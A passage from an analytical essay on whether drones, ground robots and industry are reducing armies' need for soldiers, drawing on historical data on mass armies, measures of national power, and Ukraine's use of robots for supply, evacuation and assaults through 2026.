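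The pilot shortage is more relevant to political leverage, because the scarcity of drone crews limited what the Air Force could do. Elish found that the crews' work increasingly resembled civilian employment and was discussed in terms of pay and flexibility. A state can compete for such people by raising their salaries, without offering anything to the rest of the population.

The most recent case for this view on small drones is *Integrating Tactical UAVs into the Infantry Battalion*, published on 19 November 2026 by Jack Watling and Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. It finds that adding drones to an infantry battalion "holds no such promise" of reducing its need for personnel. The drones need operators, maintainers, supplies and protection, and Watling and Tollast want drone operators to keep their core combat skills because infantry remain decisive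 for taking and holding ground. The defence analyst Stacie Pettyjohn, in The Cipher Brief's *What the U.S. Can Learn from Ukraine's Drone Revolution*, says that small drones take a lot of training to use well and that their cheap radios interfere with one another, limiting how many can attack together. Better radios would solve the interference but cost more, and more autonomy might reduce the training needed.

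Watling and Tollast also recommend using drones and ground robots for the last stretch of a supply run, to keep people out of danger. Fewer casualties would mean fewer replacements, so their finding about the size of a battalion doesn't show how many people a state must call up during a long war.

### An enemy that adapts

Soldiers respond to new weapons by spreading out, digging in and hiding, so a weapon that looks devastating on a test range kills far fewer people than expected. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, made this argument about Ukraine in Foreign Affairs and in a shorter version for Military Times, *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023). He estimated that Ukrainian artillery, even with drones to find its targets, caused about eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the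 First. That is roughly what slow, steady improvement since 1914 would have produced.

Biddle also pointed out that Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half. Germany in 1943 lost 113% of the number it began the year with, and few people then called the tank obsolete. But Germany could lose more tanks than it started with only because its factories kept building them, so the percentage reflects production as well as the danger to tanks, which weakens the comparison. These figures also all date from before small attack drones dominated the front.

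Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) had already made a similar argument about aircraft. In their account, air forces and air defences compete to find each other without being found, and drones are just a new part of that contest. They tested this on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, which many observers had taken as proof of a drone revolution. They concluded that drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and that using them well required expensive supporting equipment and highly trained people. Their theory also implies that close combat will survive, because troops on the ground can hide, especially in cities. But they studied only large drones, weighing more than 600 kilograms at take-off. Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues (2023), in *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare*, repeated the conclusion for the same class of aircraft,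 so neither study is much of a guide to small drones that chase individual soldiers.

Biddle has since explained the failure of Ukraine's 2023 offensive in the same way, as the result of an orthodox Russian defence in depth, according to the Saltzman Institute's *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs*. A newspaper column in reply, *The Ukraine war is revolutionizing military technology*, conceded that countries still need plenty of artillery and tanks but argued that the new technology was transforming war. A Carnegie Endowment paper from April 2026 argues that the changes in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs, meaning a structural shift in how wars are fought. Armies could go through such a revolution and still need as many people as before. Can Kasapoğlu argues in *Ukraine's Drone War* that combat drones have given small formations much more power, a claim that matters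 more for manpower.

Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, raise the possibility that drones look so dominant because the armies in Ukraine manoeuvre badly. If so, better-trained armies should do better against them, but the early signs are not encouraging. In a wargame called Hedgehog, ten Ukrainian drone operators defeated two NATO battalions within hours, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Future of War Is Now*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* says that American units also reportedly did poorly against Ukrainian drone units in an exercise in Germany in 2026. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, so Hedgehog is striking evidence that a few people can do a great deal of killing. But the count of ten excludes the people who built, repaired and delivered the drones, and an exercise that ends in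 hours gives the losing side no time to adapt. The ten operators also did not have to occupy anything afterwards. In October 2026 Salinas (2026), in *American Tercio*, still considered the question of a drone revolution open.

### Evidence that would refute this view

People who expect armies to go on needing soldiers can point to some bad forecasts about robots replacing them. *Ghost in the Machine* notes that the British intelligence analyst John Bassett predicted in 2017 that the American military would have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025, which did not come close to happening. General Robert Cone suggested in 2014 that robots could replace a quarter of American troops by 2030, a date still a few years away. A missed deadline is weak evidence that armies will go on needing people, though, because robots may still replace soldiers later than predicted.

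Shrinking armies are weak evidence that machines are replacing soldiers. The British Army has lost about 30% of its soldiers since 2000, and the US Army met its recruiting goal in 2024 only after cutting it from 65,000 to 55,000. Neither fact shows that machines took over the work those soldiers would have done.

A better test is the number of people behind each working machine, including repairers, drivers and contractors. If this number keeps falling fast enough as fleets grow that the whole force shrinks without losing strength, Watling and Tollast are wrong. Researchers could also compare parts of a front with similar numbers of drones but different numbers of infantry. If twice the infantry made only a small difference, the elasticity would be high. The researchers would have to account for commanders sending extra infantry where they expect the hardest fighting.

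The case that armies need people to hold ground would be weaker if a mostly robotic force kept its positions for months against an enemy with similar technology and time to look for weaknesses. The case that they need people for occupation would be weaker if a small fraction of the usual garrison kept a hostile population under control without a local militia making up the numbers.

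## The view that industry had already replaced headcount

One view is that armies stopped needing large numbers of people decades ago. On this view, the mass army belonged to one stage of industrial development, and by about 1970 wealth and factories mattered more than the number of men a state could call up. If so, drones and AI are continuing an old trend, and any political effects of needing fewer soldiers should already be visible. People who expect robots to free rulers from needing soldiers, and people who doubt it, mostly agree instead that armies have needed large numbers of people until now.

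### How railways made mass armies possible

The main evidence comes from Onorato and colleagues, who argued in the Journal of Economic History in 2014 that no state could have kept an army of millions in the field before the railway. Soldiers could walk to a battlefield, but they still needed food and ammunition. Armies mostly lived off the surrounding land, which limited how many men could stay in one place. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have run out of food if they had stayed put. Trains removed this limit, and the telegraph let generals command these larger forces. France was the first to make significant military use of railways, in its Italian campaign of 1859.

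Later inventions such as radar, lasers, satellites and guided missiles had the opposite effect, because they let an army destroy a target without first moving large numbers of men close to it. Soviet planners worried about this from the late 1970s, because their war plan relied on pushing a mass army quickly across Europe.

To test the argument, Onorato and colleagues collected troop figures for thirteen states, covering the years between 1600 and 2000 when each ranked as a great power. They counted troops under the national government's command for use against foreign enemies. They left out colonial troops, so the count understates how many people the European empires drew on. The main tests use only years of war, which gives 443 observations, each for one country in one year.

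The first test compares each country with itself before and after three dates: the French Revolution in 1789, the Italian campaign in 1859, and 1970, when modern cruise missiles were becoming practical weapons. Each change in the table is added to the earlier ones. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| After | Change in army size | Change in participation rate (percentage points) |
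| --- | --- | --- |
| 1789 | −24,000 (138,000) | +0.3 (0.2) |
| 1859 | +2,031,000 (545,000) | +2.1 (0.4) |
| 1970 | −1,166,000 (448,000) | −2.0 (0.6) |

Dates alone can't show that railways were responsible, so the second test adds the length of each country's railway track and whether it had cruise missiles. Every extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, or 32,000 to 35,000 after allowing for factors such as population and income. With track and missiles included, the jump in army size after 1859 shrinks from two million to about 220,000, which could be due to chance. But the jump in the participation rate shrinks only from 2.1 points to 1.2 and remains statistically significant, so something besides the length of track must explain more than half of the original jump. Breech-loading rifles, which Onorato and colleagues mention, may be part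 of the explanation.

Onorato and colleagues cite research by the economic historian Dan Bogart as evidence against the possibility that states built more railways because they were planning large wars. Governments facing military threats tended to nationalize their railways, but they then built less new track than countries that kept theirs private. The link between track and army size also holds when the two world wars are excluded, and a weaker link appears in a sample of 60 countries since 1816. Trains help armies more than navies, and between 1813 and 1917 Britain's army grew by 1,231% while its navy grew by a little over 150%. That comparison is only suggestive, because trench warfare in France would also have required a much larger army, but overall the case that railways helped armies grow is good.

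### Why missiles explain less

The evidence that precise long-range weapons ended the mass army is much weaker. Great powers with cruise missiles put 1.3 percentage points less of their population in uniform during wars, or about 3 points less with the full set of controls. The estimated reduction in army size is hard to trust because it grows from about 430,000 soldiers to more than three million when Onorato and colleagues add the controls. It also disappears if both world wars are left out.

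They also get similar results if they replace cruise missiles with nuclear weapons, so the data aren't enough to tell whether armies shrank because weapons became precise, because nuclear weapons deterred large wars, or because no third world war happened to break out. For Britain, which has unbroken figures from 1728, they use a statistical procedure to find the dates when the army changed most. Those dates are 1914 and 1954, which look more like the start and end of an age of very large wars than like changes in technology. They find no significant link between having cruise missiles and giving up conscription.

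Onorato and colleagues acknowledge that France has not faced a war since 1945 that would have required a mass army. Ukraine has faced one, and although both it and Russia have precise missiles, each has called up hundreds of thousands of people. The figures therefore show that great powers stopped using mass armies, but not that a state fighting for its survival could do without one.

### A revolution that raised the ceiling only a little

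Many scholars date the mass army to the French Revolution, when the idea of the "nation in arms" supposedly let governments call on everyone. The table shows no such jump for the great powers as a group. In France, the army reached about 732,000 in 1794, twice its previous peak in 1747, and 2.7% of the population was serving. A year later the rate was back to 1.7%. Napoleon had 800,000 men in 1812, again 2.7% of the population. The French army of 1918 was 6.6 times as large, and the participation rate was six times as high.

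The early figures are rough. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage's *Online Appendix for Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) lists only five estimates of Spain's army between 1600 and 1808. It also gives the Napoleonic armies' strength on paper, so the real armies were probably smaller and the contrast with 1918 even greater. Still, "no watershed" is fair for the great powers together but a little strong for France, because doubling an army is a considerable achievement.

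Politics also mattered more after railways spread. Onorato and colleagues use literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, since schools taught children to be loyal to the nation. Literacy was associated with larger armies only in countries with extensive railways. Democracies at war also had participation rates about 1.3 points higher than other states, though their armies were not significantly larger. Transport seems to have limited how large an army could be, while a government's influence over its people seems to have determined how close it came to that limit.

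### Counting people in measures of national power

If headcount stopped mattering so much, then measures of power that include it may be misleading. The most widely used one is the Composite Index of National Capability. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* calculates it for every state from 1816 to 2022 by taking the state's share of the world total for six things and averaging the shares:

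index = (total population + urban population + military personnel + military spending + energy use + iron and steel production) / 6

The first three are all counts of people, so headcount makes up half of the index and can greatly affect a country's score. For example, a typing error in version 3.0 gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of 1.004 million. Correcting the error cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

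The political scientist Michael Beckley has proposed a much simpler measure:

power = GDP × GDP per head = GDP² / population

Beckley reasons that a country has to feed, police and protect its own people before it can use its wealth against anyone else. A large, poor population may consume nearly everything it produces, and GDP per head is a rough guide to how much is left over. If GDP stays fixed, doubling the population halves a country's power on his measure. But if the extra people are as productive as everyone else, GDP doubles too, and so does power.

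This example compares the two measures for two invented countries, each with a GDP of $2 trillion. Country A has 200 million people and a GDP per head of $10,000, while Country B has 40 million people and $50,000 per head. The first six rows are shares of the world total.

| | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total population | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Urban population | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Military personnel | 3.0% | 0.6% |
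| Military spending | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Energy use | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Iron and steel production | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| **Correlates of War index** | **0.020** | **0.010** |
| **GDP × GDP per head** | **2 × 10¹⁶** | **10 × 10¹⁶** |

On the Correlates of War index, A is twice as strong as B, and almost the whole gap comes from the three counts of people. On Beckley's measure, B is five times as strong as A. If A replaces half its soldiers with machines and loses no fighting strength, its share of military personnel falls to about 1.5% and its index falls to about 0.0175, even though A is no weaker. Beckley's measure doesn't change. Neither measure directly counts drones or the capacity to make them.

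Beckley's formula fits the Soviet Union poorly. Lind (2024), who used the great powers of 1820 to 1990 to set a threshold for great-power status, puts the Soviet economy at its peak at about 44% the size of the American one. Because the Soviet Union also had more people, the formula gives it less than a fifth of American power (0.44² is about 0.19). Yet it kept up a military rivalry with the United States for decades. Lind finds that great powers often had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's GDP, and concludes that China is already a superpower whether or not it overtakes the United States. India, the world's most populous country, does not qualify, mainly because it spends far too little on its military. A large population is therefore not enough, but a government willing to spend heavily on its military can compete with a much richer rival.

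### Strength as the capacity to build robots

The current form of the view focuses on robots instead of steel. Andreas Urbanski, who worked on AI partnerships at Google Cloud and on military hardware at Airbus Defence and Space, sets it out in RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* (2026). He argues that if machines do most of the fighting in the next conventional war, military power will be the capacity to combine AI with robotics and build the resulting machines by the million. He thinks China is well ahead in this capacity.

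By Urbanski's figures, China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, roughly nine times as many as the United States and eleven times as many as Germany. Chinese firms had close to 90% of the world market for humanoid robots in 2025. Two of them, Unitree and AgiBot, sold more than 5,000 each, while all American makers together sold fewer than 500. Parts for a Western robot cost nearly three times as much as parts for a Chinese one. China also makes at least 90% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors, so it could hold up production elsewhere by refusing to sell them. By the middle of 2026, the Pentagon had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems ordered under its drone initiative.

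These numbers are better evidence about manufacturing than about fighting. Most industrial robots weld or move parts in factories, and Urbanski expects the machines that fight to be four-legged robots, aircraft and boats rather than humanoids. He argues that they all need similar motors, batteries and sensors, which is reasonable, but estimates of what China could produce in a war are little better than guesses. Urbanski cites an estimate of nearly a billion armed drones a year, while Azhnyuk's figure for small attack drones was 4 billion. The argument also depends on autonomy, because otherwise the supply of pilots would limit how many machines could fight.

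China is also a poor test of whether factories have replaced people as the source of strength, because it has huge numbers of both. Urbanski expects its population to fall by 250 million by 2050 and treats this as a reason for Beijing to build machines. If China's military power keeps growing while its population shrinks, that will be better evidence for the view than any available now.

### Whether small, rich states gain most

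If machines can replace soldiers, a country with money and few people should benefit more than one with many people and little money. The retired Marine general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain made this case for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2018. They argued that the number of able-bodied people may no longer be a reliable guide to a country's military potential. A rich state could attract talented engineers, buy technology from abroad and invest in ships and aircraft that need hardly any crew. Their examples were Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which had already gained influence well beyond their size. Husain founded SparkCognition, an AI company, and Allen sat on its board, so both had an interest in governments believing this.

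The Emirates' operations in Libya fit the argument only partly, since Allen and Husain say the Emirates relied on contracted forces as well as advanced equipment. Sweden and the Dutch Republic also hired foreign soldiers in the seventeenth century. Both were considered great powers for about a hundred years, Sweden until 1721 and the Dutch Republic until 1713, and neither regained that status. Money did not protect them for long from larger states that learned to raise money and men on the same scale.

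Urbanski's argument also suggests a disadvantage for small states, since one that buys its drones, or the magnets inside them, depends on whoever makes them. Allen and Husain acknowledge that large powers can use AI too, for example by turning old aircraft into drones, as China has done with fighter jets designed in the 1950s and 1960s. A small, rich state would therefore gain a great deal against a poor and populous neighbour, but probably not against a large industrial power. A small country also has fewer places to put its factories, which makes them easier to destroy.

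### People as workers and taxpayers

One reply is that a large population should still be an advantage even if few people serve in the military, because people design robots, build them and fund them through taxes. A country with twice as many people as another and the same productivity per person is also twice as powerful on Beckley's measure.

This reply is probably weakest on factory work. Suppose a small drone takes five hours to assemble and a worker works 1,800 hours a year. Assembling four million drones in a year, about what Ukraine made in 2025, would then take only about 11,000 workers. Making the batteries, motors and chips takes many more, but the total could still be far smaller than a mass army. Allen and Husain expected "dark factories", which run with no workers inside, to reduce the number of workers further.

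How soon that happens depends partly on how often designs change. Urbanski notes that car plants are set up to build the same model for years, while Ukraine redesigns its drones within weeks. A fully automated line is easiest to justify when the product stays the same, so people may keep doing more of the work in drone factories than in shell factories. Urbanski also cites a Stanford finding that AI robots fail nine out of ten everyday tasks. Better AI could solve both problems and also do more of the engineering.

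People's importance as taxpayers would last longest, because it comes from the whole economy. A standard formula shows how far automation would have to go:

output = K^(1−s) × L^s

In a Cobb-Douglas model of the economy, the effect of losing workers depends on the share of income that goes to them. If that share is 60% and a country loses half its workers but keeps all its machines, its output falls by 34%. If automation has reduced the share to 30%, output falls by 19%, and at 10% it falls by only 7%. Automating arms factories would barely change the share, because they are a small part of the economy. Population will therefore matter for military power until machines do most civilian work as well, though by then a government could be taxing the machines' owners instead of workers.

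A government that depends on people for taxes rather than military service has to worry about strikes, emigration and tax evasion, but it doesn't have to ask most of them to risk their lives. This doesn't settle whether taxpayers have as much political influence as soldiers.

### Where the three views part

The three views disagree on four questions, and an answer to one doesn't settle the others. For example, machines might take over most of the fighting without anyone losing the vote. An army could also still need many people while a ruler gained tighter control over its most powerful weapons.

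| Question | Machine armies free rulers from the people | Armies will go on needing people | Industry had already replaced headcount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can machines replace soldiers on the battlefield? | Yes, once autonomous weapons are cheaper and better than infantry | For some tasks, but new jobs appear and people must still hold ground | Aircraft and missiles had already replaced many, and robots will replace more |
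| Do political rights depend on the need for soldiers? | To a large extent, so rights are in danger | If they do, the continuing need for soldiers helps protect them | If they did, rights should have weakened after the drafts ended |
| Does the need for soldiers restrain governments from war? | Yes, and machines will remove the restraint | Yes, and it will last as long as people still have to fight | Any such restraint should have weakened when small professional forces replaced conscripts |
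| Who controls the armed forces? | Whoever commands the machines, with little need for anyone's loyalty | Rulers who must still win the obedience of many soldiers and operators | Rulers who already depend on fewer soldiers, and increasingly on engineers and suppliers |

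## What robots and drones have replaced in Ukraine, and what they have not

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of whether machines can replace soldiers. Both armies use drones and ground robots on a large scale, and both are struggling to find enough people. By late 2026, robots had taken over much of the transport near the front in Ukraine's most advanced units, but taking and holding ground still required soldiers.

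Most of the figures come from the two armies or from officers with an interest in promoting their units, and some contradict each other. In November 2026, Ukraine said it had hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots since January, but its General Staff's tally since 2022 was only 3,213, according to *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026). Such figures indicate a trend more reliably than an exact total.

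### A thousand robot runs a day

Ground robots in Ukraine carried out about 2,900 supply and evacuation missions in November 2025, according to *Defence Forces expand use of UGVs* (2026), from the news site Censor.NET. In *Robots at work* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 7,511 in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, using data from DELTA, the software Ukrainian units use to share a live picture of the battlefield. The ministry has since reported 28,491 for September and 31,398 for October, about a thousand a day, according to Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026).

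The real growth may be somewhat slower. Units earn points for verified missions and can spend them on equipment, so they have a reason to log runs they might once have left out. The labels have also changed. Censor.NET described the March total as "combat and logistics" missions, while the ministry now calls almost the same number supply and evacuation. A count of missions also doesn't measure how much the robots carried.

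Ground robots are also a small part of the unmanned war. Ukrainian troops logged more than 1.8 million completed missions in the Mission Control system in September, according to Ukrinform's *У Mission Control за вересень зафіксували понад 1,8 мільйона виконаних місій* (2026). If the two systems count the same way, supply and evacuation by ground robot made up about 1.6% of that total.

Ground robots mostly do transport work. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and about 2% are combat, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). The Third Army Corps, which includes the brigade, has reported a split of 70% for supply and evacuation and 30% for attack, according to Euromaidan Press. Both could be right, because the corps's figure describes its fleet rather than its tasks, and a robot that blows itself up makes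 only one trip. For example, if 30 robots attack once each and 70 others make 20 deliveries each, attacks account for 30 of 1,430 tasks, or about 2%.

In some units, robots now do most of the supply work. They handle up to 90% of deliveries in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, according to Bidochko. The 3rd Assault Brigade says robots carry out all its battlefield evacuations. A battalion commander put robots' share of the Third Army Corps's frontline logistics at about 80% in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026).

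These units are ahead of the rest of the army. In April 2026 a scandal broke out because soldiers of the 14th Mechanized Brigade had repeatedly gone without food and water at their positions near Kupiansk. Russian strikes on river crossings had disrupted their supplies, and the brigade's command had hidden the problem, according to LB.ua's *If there’s a chance to replenish supplies at positions* (2026).

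### Why the last kilometres became so dangerous

Large trucks can bring supplies to distribution points in the rear. From there, soldiers move the supplies into pickups, then onto all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally onto their own backs. The loads get smaller at each step, and each transfer creates a pattern that Russian reconnaissance can spot.

Drones made moving in and out of positions the most dangerous task at the front. The zone in which they attack anything that moves grew from a few kilometres near the front to between 15 and 20 within about a year, according to the Lowy Institute (2025), an Australian think tank. Some of these drones trail a fibre-optic cable, so jamming cannot stop them. Units lost so many pickup trucks that they ran short. Bidochko cites cases of soldiers who had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions.

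Drones also gave the carriers more work. Units scattered into small, fortified positions to survive, so carriers had more places to supply and more batteries, jammers and building materials to bring. Robots are therefore now saving some labour that drones created.

Ground robots carry supplies to the front from the last point a vehicle can reach with tolerable risk. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, orders come in from the front, software schedules them, and a crew loads and sends the robot. Viktor Pavlov, an officer in the brigade's robot battalion, compares this system to the delivery app Glovo in an interview, *«UGVs Are Basically Glovo at War»* (Koval, 2026). An operator steers the robot remotely, often at night, when Russian drones are less likely to spot it. Heavy aerial drones also carry supplies, and bring some of the most forward positions almost all their food, ammunition and water.

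Robots also carry wounded soldiers back from the front. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot travelled about 12 kilometres each way to collect a wounded soldier along a route too heavily mined for an ordinary vehicle. The trip took 12 hours, and the soldier survived even though a drone hit the robot. Another soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back. Many people could have died if seven rescue teams had taken the same route, and a commander might well have stopped after sending the first.

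### Attacks without infantry

The Khartiia brigade carried out the first documented all-robot assault in December 2024. The following summer, two Russian soldiers surrendered to robots and drones from NC13, a robot assault company in the 3rd Assault Brigade. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko reported for CNN that the machines' pilot was miles behind the front. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands NC13, said the company took the position without firing a shot.

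In July 2026 fighters from Ukraine's 123rd Brigade used an uncrewed boat to land a ground robot on the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea. The robot opened fire with a machine gun. Its operators controlled the gun remotely, with AI to help aim it, but Bidochko's account doesn't give their location. Commandos had raided the spit in August 2024 and then withdrawn. The robot took their place in a raid, which is much easier than holding the spit.

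A larger attack near Lyman in November 2026 apparently failed. Russian Telegram channels reported that Ukraine's Third Army Corps had sent 28 armed robots, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried pairs of anti-tank weapons and eight were mobile bombs. No soldiers went with them, and Russian drones stopped the attack, according to Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026). Ukraine lost no infantry, so it could try again.

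NC13 calculated that achieving results similar to those of its robots in 164 assaults would have taken about 2,300 infantry soldiers, half of whom could have been killed or wounded, according to UNN's *Russian troops are retreating under the pressure of Ukrainian robotic systems*. That is about 14 soldiers and seven casualties per assault. But a commander short of infantry would probably not have ordered 164 assaults with such heavy expected losses. Many of these attacks may have happened only because robots put fewer soldiers at risk, in which case the robots allowed more fighting but replaced fewer than 2,300 soldiers.

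None of these attacks shows that robots can hold ground for long. According to the Lowy Institute, a robot with a gun turret can drive up to a Russian dugout and destroy it, but it then withdraws.

### What Operation Vivaldi needed from its infantry

Operation Vivaldi, the Third Army Corps's counteroffensive near Lyman, is a better test because it lasted for months. It began in secret in May 2026, and by mid-October the corps said it had regained 277 square kilometres and 16 settlements.

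The corps sent machines ahead of its soldiers. *Silence, Delusion and Robots* (Axe, 2026) describes how ground robots raked up minefields, and how remote-controlled old armoured carriers packed with anti-tank mines blasted Russian fortifications. Bomber drones also set down small explosive robots beside Russian positions at night, and operators drove the robots into the bunkers. Combat engineers and assault troops would otherwise have done this work.

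*Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026) points out that infantry then had to ride in and hold the ground the robots had opened up. Their armoured vehicles reached heavily fortified Russian positions without coming under drone attack. The Institute for the Study of War took this as a sign that Ukraine had gained an advantage in drones, according to *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (Zoria, 2026). In this case, machines made infantry more useful by letting them cross ground where they would normally have been killed.

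Axe thinks the Russians almost certainly had more soldiers in the area, and that robots more than made up the difference. He also credits the corps's secrecy, a Russian advance that had left its flanks exposed, and Russian officers who hid bad news from their superiors, so nobody can tell how many soldiers the robots made up for. Christopher Tuck of King's College London told Reuters that Vivaldi was a local success and had not decisively changed the war, according to EconoTimes.

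### The labour a robot saves

Operating any drone or robot takes people away from other work. For *Inside Operation Vivaldi*, Delyurman (2026) spent time with a strike-drone crew of four who lived in a dugout less than 10 kilometres from the contested zone. Two of them set up and launched the drone, one flew it and one helped navigate. They waited hours for the order, then sent one drone at a howitzer.

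Ground robots need crews too. The Lowy Institute reported in 2025 that each mission typically took a team of soldiers to supervise and support it. A soldier told Small Wars Journal that evacuations also need distraction manoeuvres, artillery and drones to protect the wounded person. Pavlov says every combat unit needs a workshop with mechanics, welders, network engineers and radio technicians. His battalion didn't have enough people for its growing number of combat tasks.

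These sources allow a rough estimate of the labour saved, with some assumptions:

- A robot carries 200 kilograms per run, the low end of the range in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces have carried out over 66,000 missions using ground robotic systems* (2026).
- A soldier on foot can carry 25 kilograms of supplies and makes one trip a day.
- Each run takes a crew of four, including a share of the repair work.
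- All the runs carry supplies, although some are really evacuations.

The table applies these assumptions to October's thousand runs a day. The second row compares robots with trucks that have two soldiers on board, assuming the roads are safe enough to drive and each truck carries the same load once a day.

| Alternative to robots | People needed without robots | Robot crews making one run a day | Robot crews making two runs a day |
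| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying on foot | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Driving a truck | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

Moving loads by robot takes 4,000 to 6,000 fewer people than carrying everything by hand. It takes at least as many people as using trucks, and may take 2,000 more. Even a saving of 6,000 is small for an army that analysts think is short of 300,000 people.

The labor a robot saves depends on how long it lasts. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal in 2025 that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, or one every 30. If a crew makes one run a day, 30 runs take 120 person-days and replace 240 person-days of carrying by hand, so each robot saves 120 person-days. But in the first seven months of 2026, Ukraine contracted for more than 22,000 robots, while its ground robots made about 86,000 supply and evacuation runs. That is only about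 four runs per robot ordered, perhaps because many had not arrived or were doing other jobs. If robots did last only four runs, each would save 16 person-days, and the labor of building it could cancel that out.

The number of casualties avoided is probably more important. Suppose the carrier were killed or wounded on one trip in 200. Then 8,000 trips a day would cause 40 casualties a day, or about 1,200 a month. After five months, the total would match the highest estimate of labour saved. The casualty rate is invented, but the example shows why a robot that frees few soldiers for other work can still greatly reduce the need for replacements. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) similarly concludes that remotely operated robots don't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, but that when one is destroyed, its operator survives.

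### An army short of people

In some sectors, at most 12 Ukrainian fighters hold between 5 and 10 kilometres of front. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) also reports that frontline units often have only 50% to 60% of the people they should have, and some have as few as 30%. The average frontline soldier is in their mid-forties.

In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and about two million men were evading mobilization. If all the absent soldiers returned, they would fill two-thirds of the estimated shortfall of 300,000 soldiers. The shortage therefore depends at least as much on willingness to serve as on population size. How officers run a brigade also matters. The 53rd Brigade recorded up to 380 unauthorized absences a month in spring 2026, before a new command improved recruitment and retention,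 according to NV's *Ukraine's 53rd Brigade improves recruitment and AWOL returns* (2026).

Robots may help with this problem by creating jobs that people are more willing to do. About half of the fighters in NC13 had previously gone absent without leave, according to dev.ua's *50% of our unit's fighters are former SZChshnyky*. They may have joined because of the unit's reputation or commander rather than its robots, and one company is a small sample. But if safer posts bring back people who refused to serve in the infantry, robots could strengthen Ukraine more this way than by saving carriers.

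So far, robots have not ended Ukraine's troop shortage. The shortage was still serious in October 2026, according to ABC News' *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026), even though robot missions reached a record that month.

### Russian losses and the demand for recruits

Drones can also increase an army's need for people by killing its soldiers faster. Ukraine aims to inflict about 35,000 Russian casualties a month and says it has met this target in 2026, according to NDTV's *Ukraine Is Using Soldiers That Don't Need Food Or Water*. It claimed 22,880 in one ten-day period, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Just Lost Nearly 23,000 Troops in 10 Days*. At that rate, the monthly total would be almost 69,000. Ukraine has an obvious reason to publish high numbers, but other estimates are also very high. The British intelligence agency GCHQ puts Russia's military deaths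 at around 500,000.

Russia has responded by looking for more people. Yurii Fedorenko, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, says that Russia's losses exceed its recruitment, so it pays foreigners to fight and sends mobilized men to the front within five to seven days (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia now sends mobilized men to front in 5 to 7 days*). He also thinks that fewer clashes on some fronts show Russia is running out of men, though an army might attack less for other reasons.

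Ukraine hopes these losses will force the Kremlin to recruit more from the cities and middle classes, the people Putin has tried hardest to spare. The strategy depends on Putin still needing soldiers and still having to worry about whom he recruits. If both conditions hold, Ukrainian drones may be increasing the political leverage of ordinary Russians, at least until Russia can attack with machines instead of soldiers.

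Russia also uses ground robots for supply. Ukraine says destroying them has forced Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. If this is right, the robots had been doing Russian soldiers' work, and an army loses this benefit when its enemy destroys robots faster than factories can replace them.

### Replaced, protected or made up for

Ground robots have mainly protected soldiers. A soldier who used to carry ammunition through the kill zone can now send it by robot from a safer place, but is usually still needed to help move it. Robots have also replaced some carriers outright, along with some of the engineers who would have cleared mines or blown up bunkers.

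Along the front as a whole, drones, mines and artillery have mostly made up for the shortage of soldiers. Ukraine thinned its infantry to one or two people per kilometre because it ran short of infantry, not because it had found that machines could do the rest of the work. The line has held better than one would expect with so few soldiers. October 2026 was the second month in a row in which Russia lost more territory than it gained, according to an Institute for the Study of War assessment reported by EconoTimes.

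Ukraine's experience is good evidence that a defender with drones can get by with far fewer soldiers at the front than armies once thought necessary. It doesn't show that more soldiers would have added little. Units with the fewest infantry have the strongest reason to rely on machines, so comparing them with better-staffed units could make machines look like poor substitutes for soldiers even if they are good ones. Russia's shortage of men may also explain part of Ukraine's success.

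Ukrainian commanders still want more infantry, but some expect to need less of it. Machines are already good substitutes for soldiers carrying water, though poor ones for soldiers clearing cellars. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, plans to replace roughly one in three infantry roles with unmanned systems. If his corps does this and holds its ground, it will be much harder to argue that armies will keep needing as many people.

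### What remote control can show about autonomy

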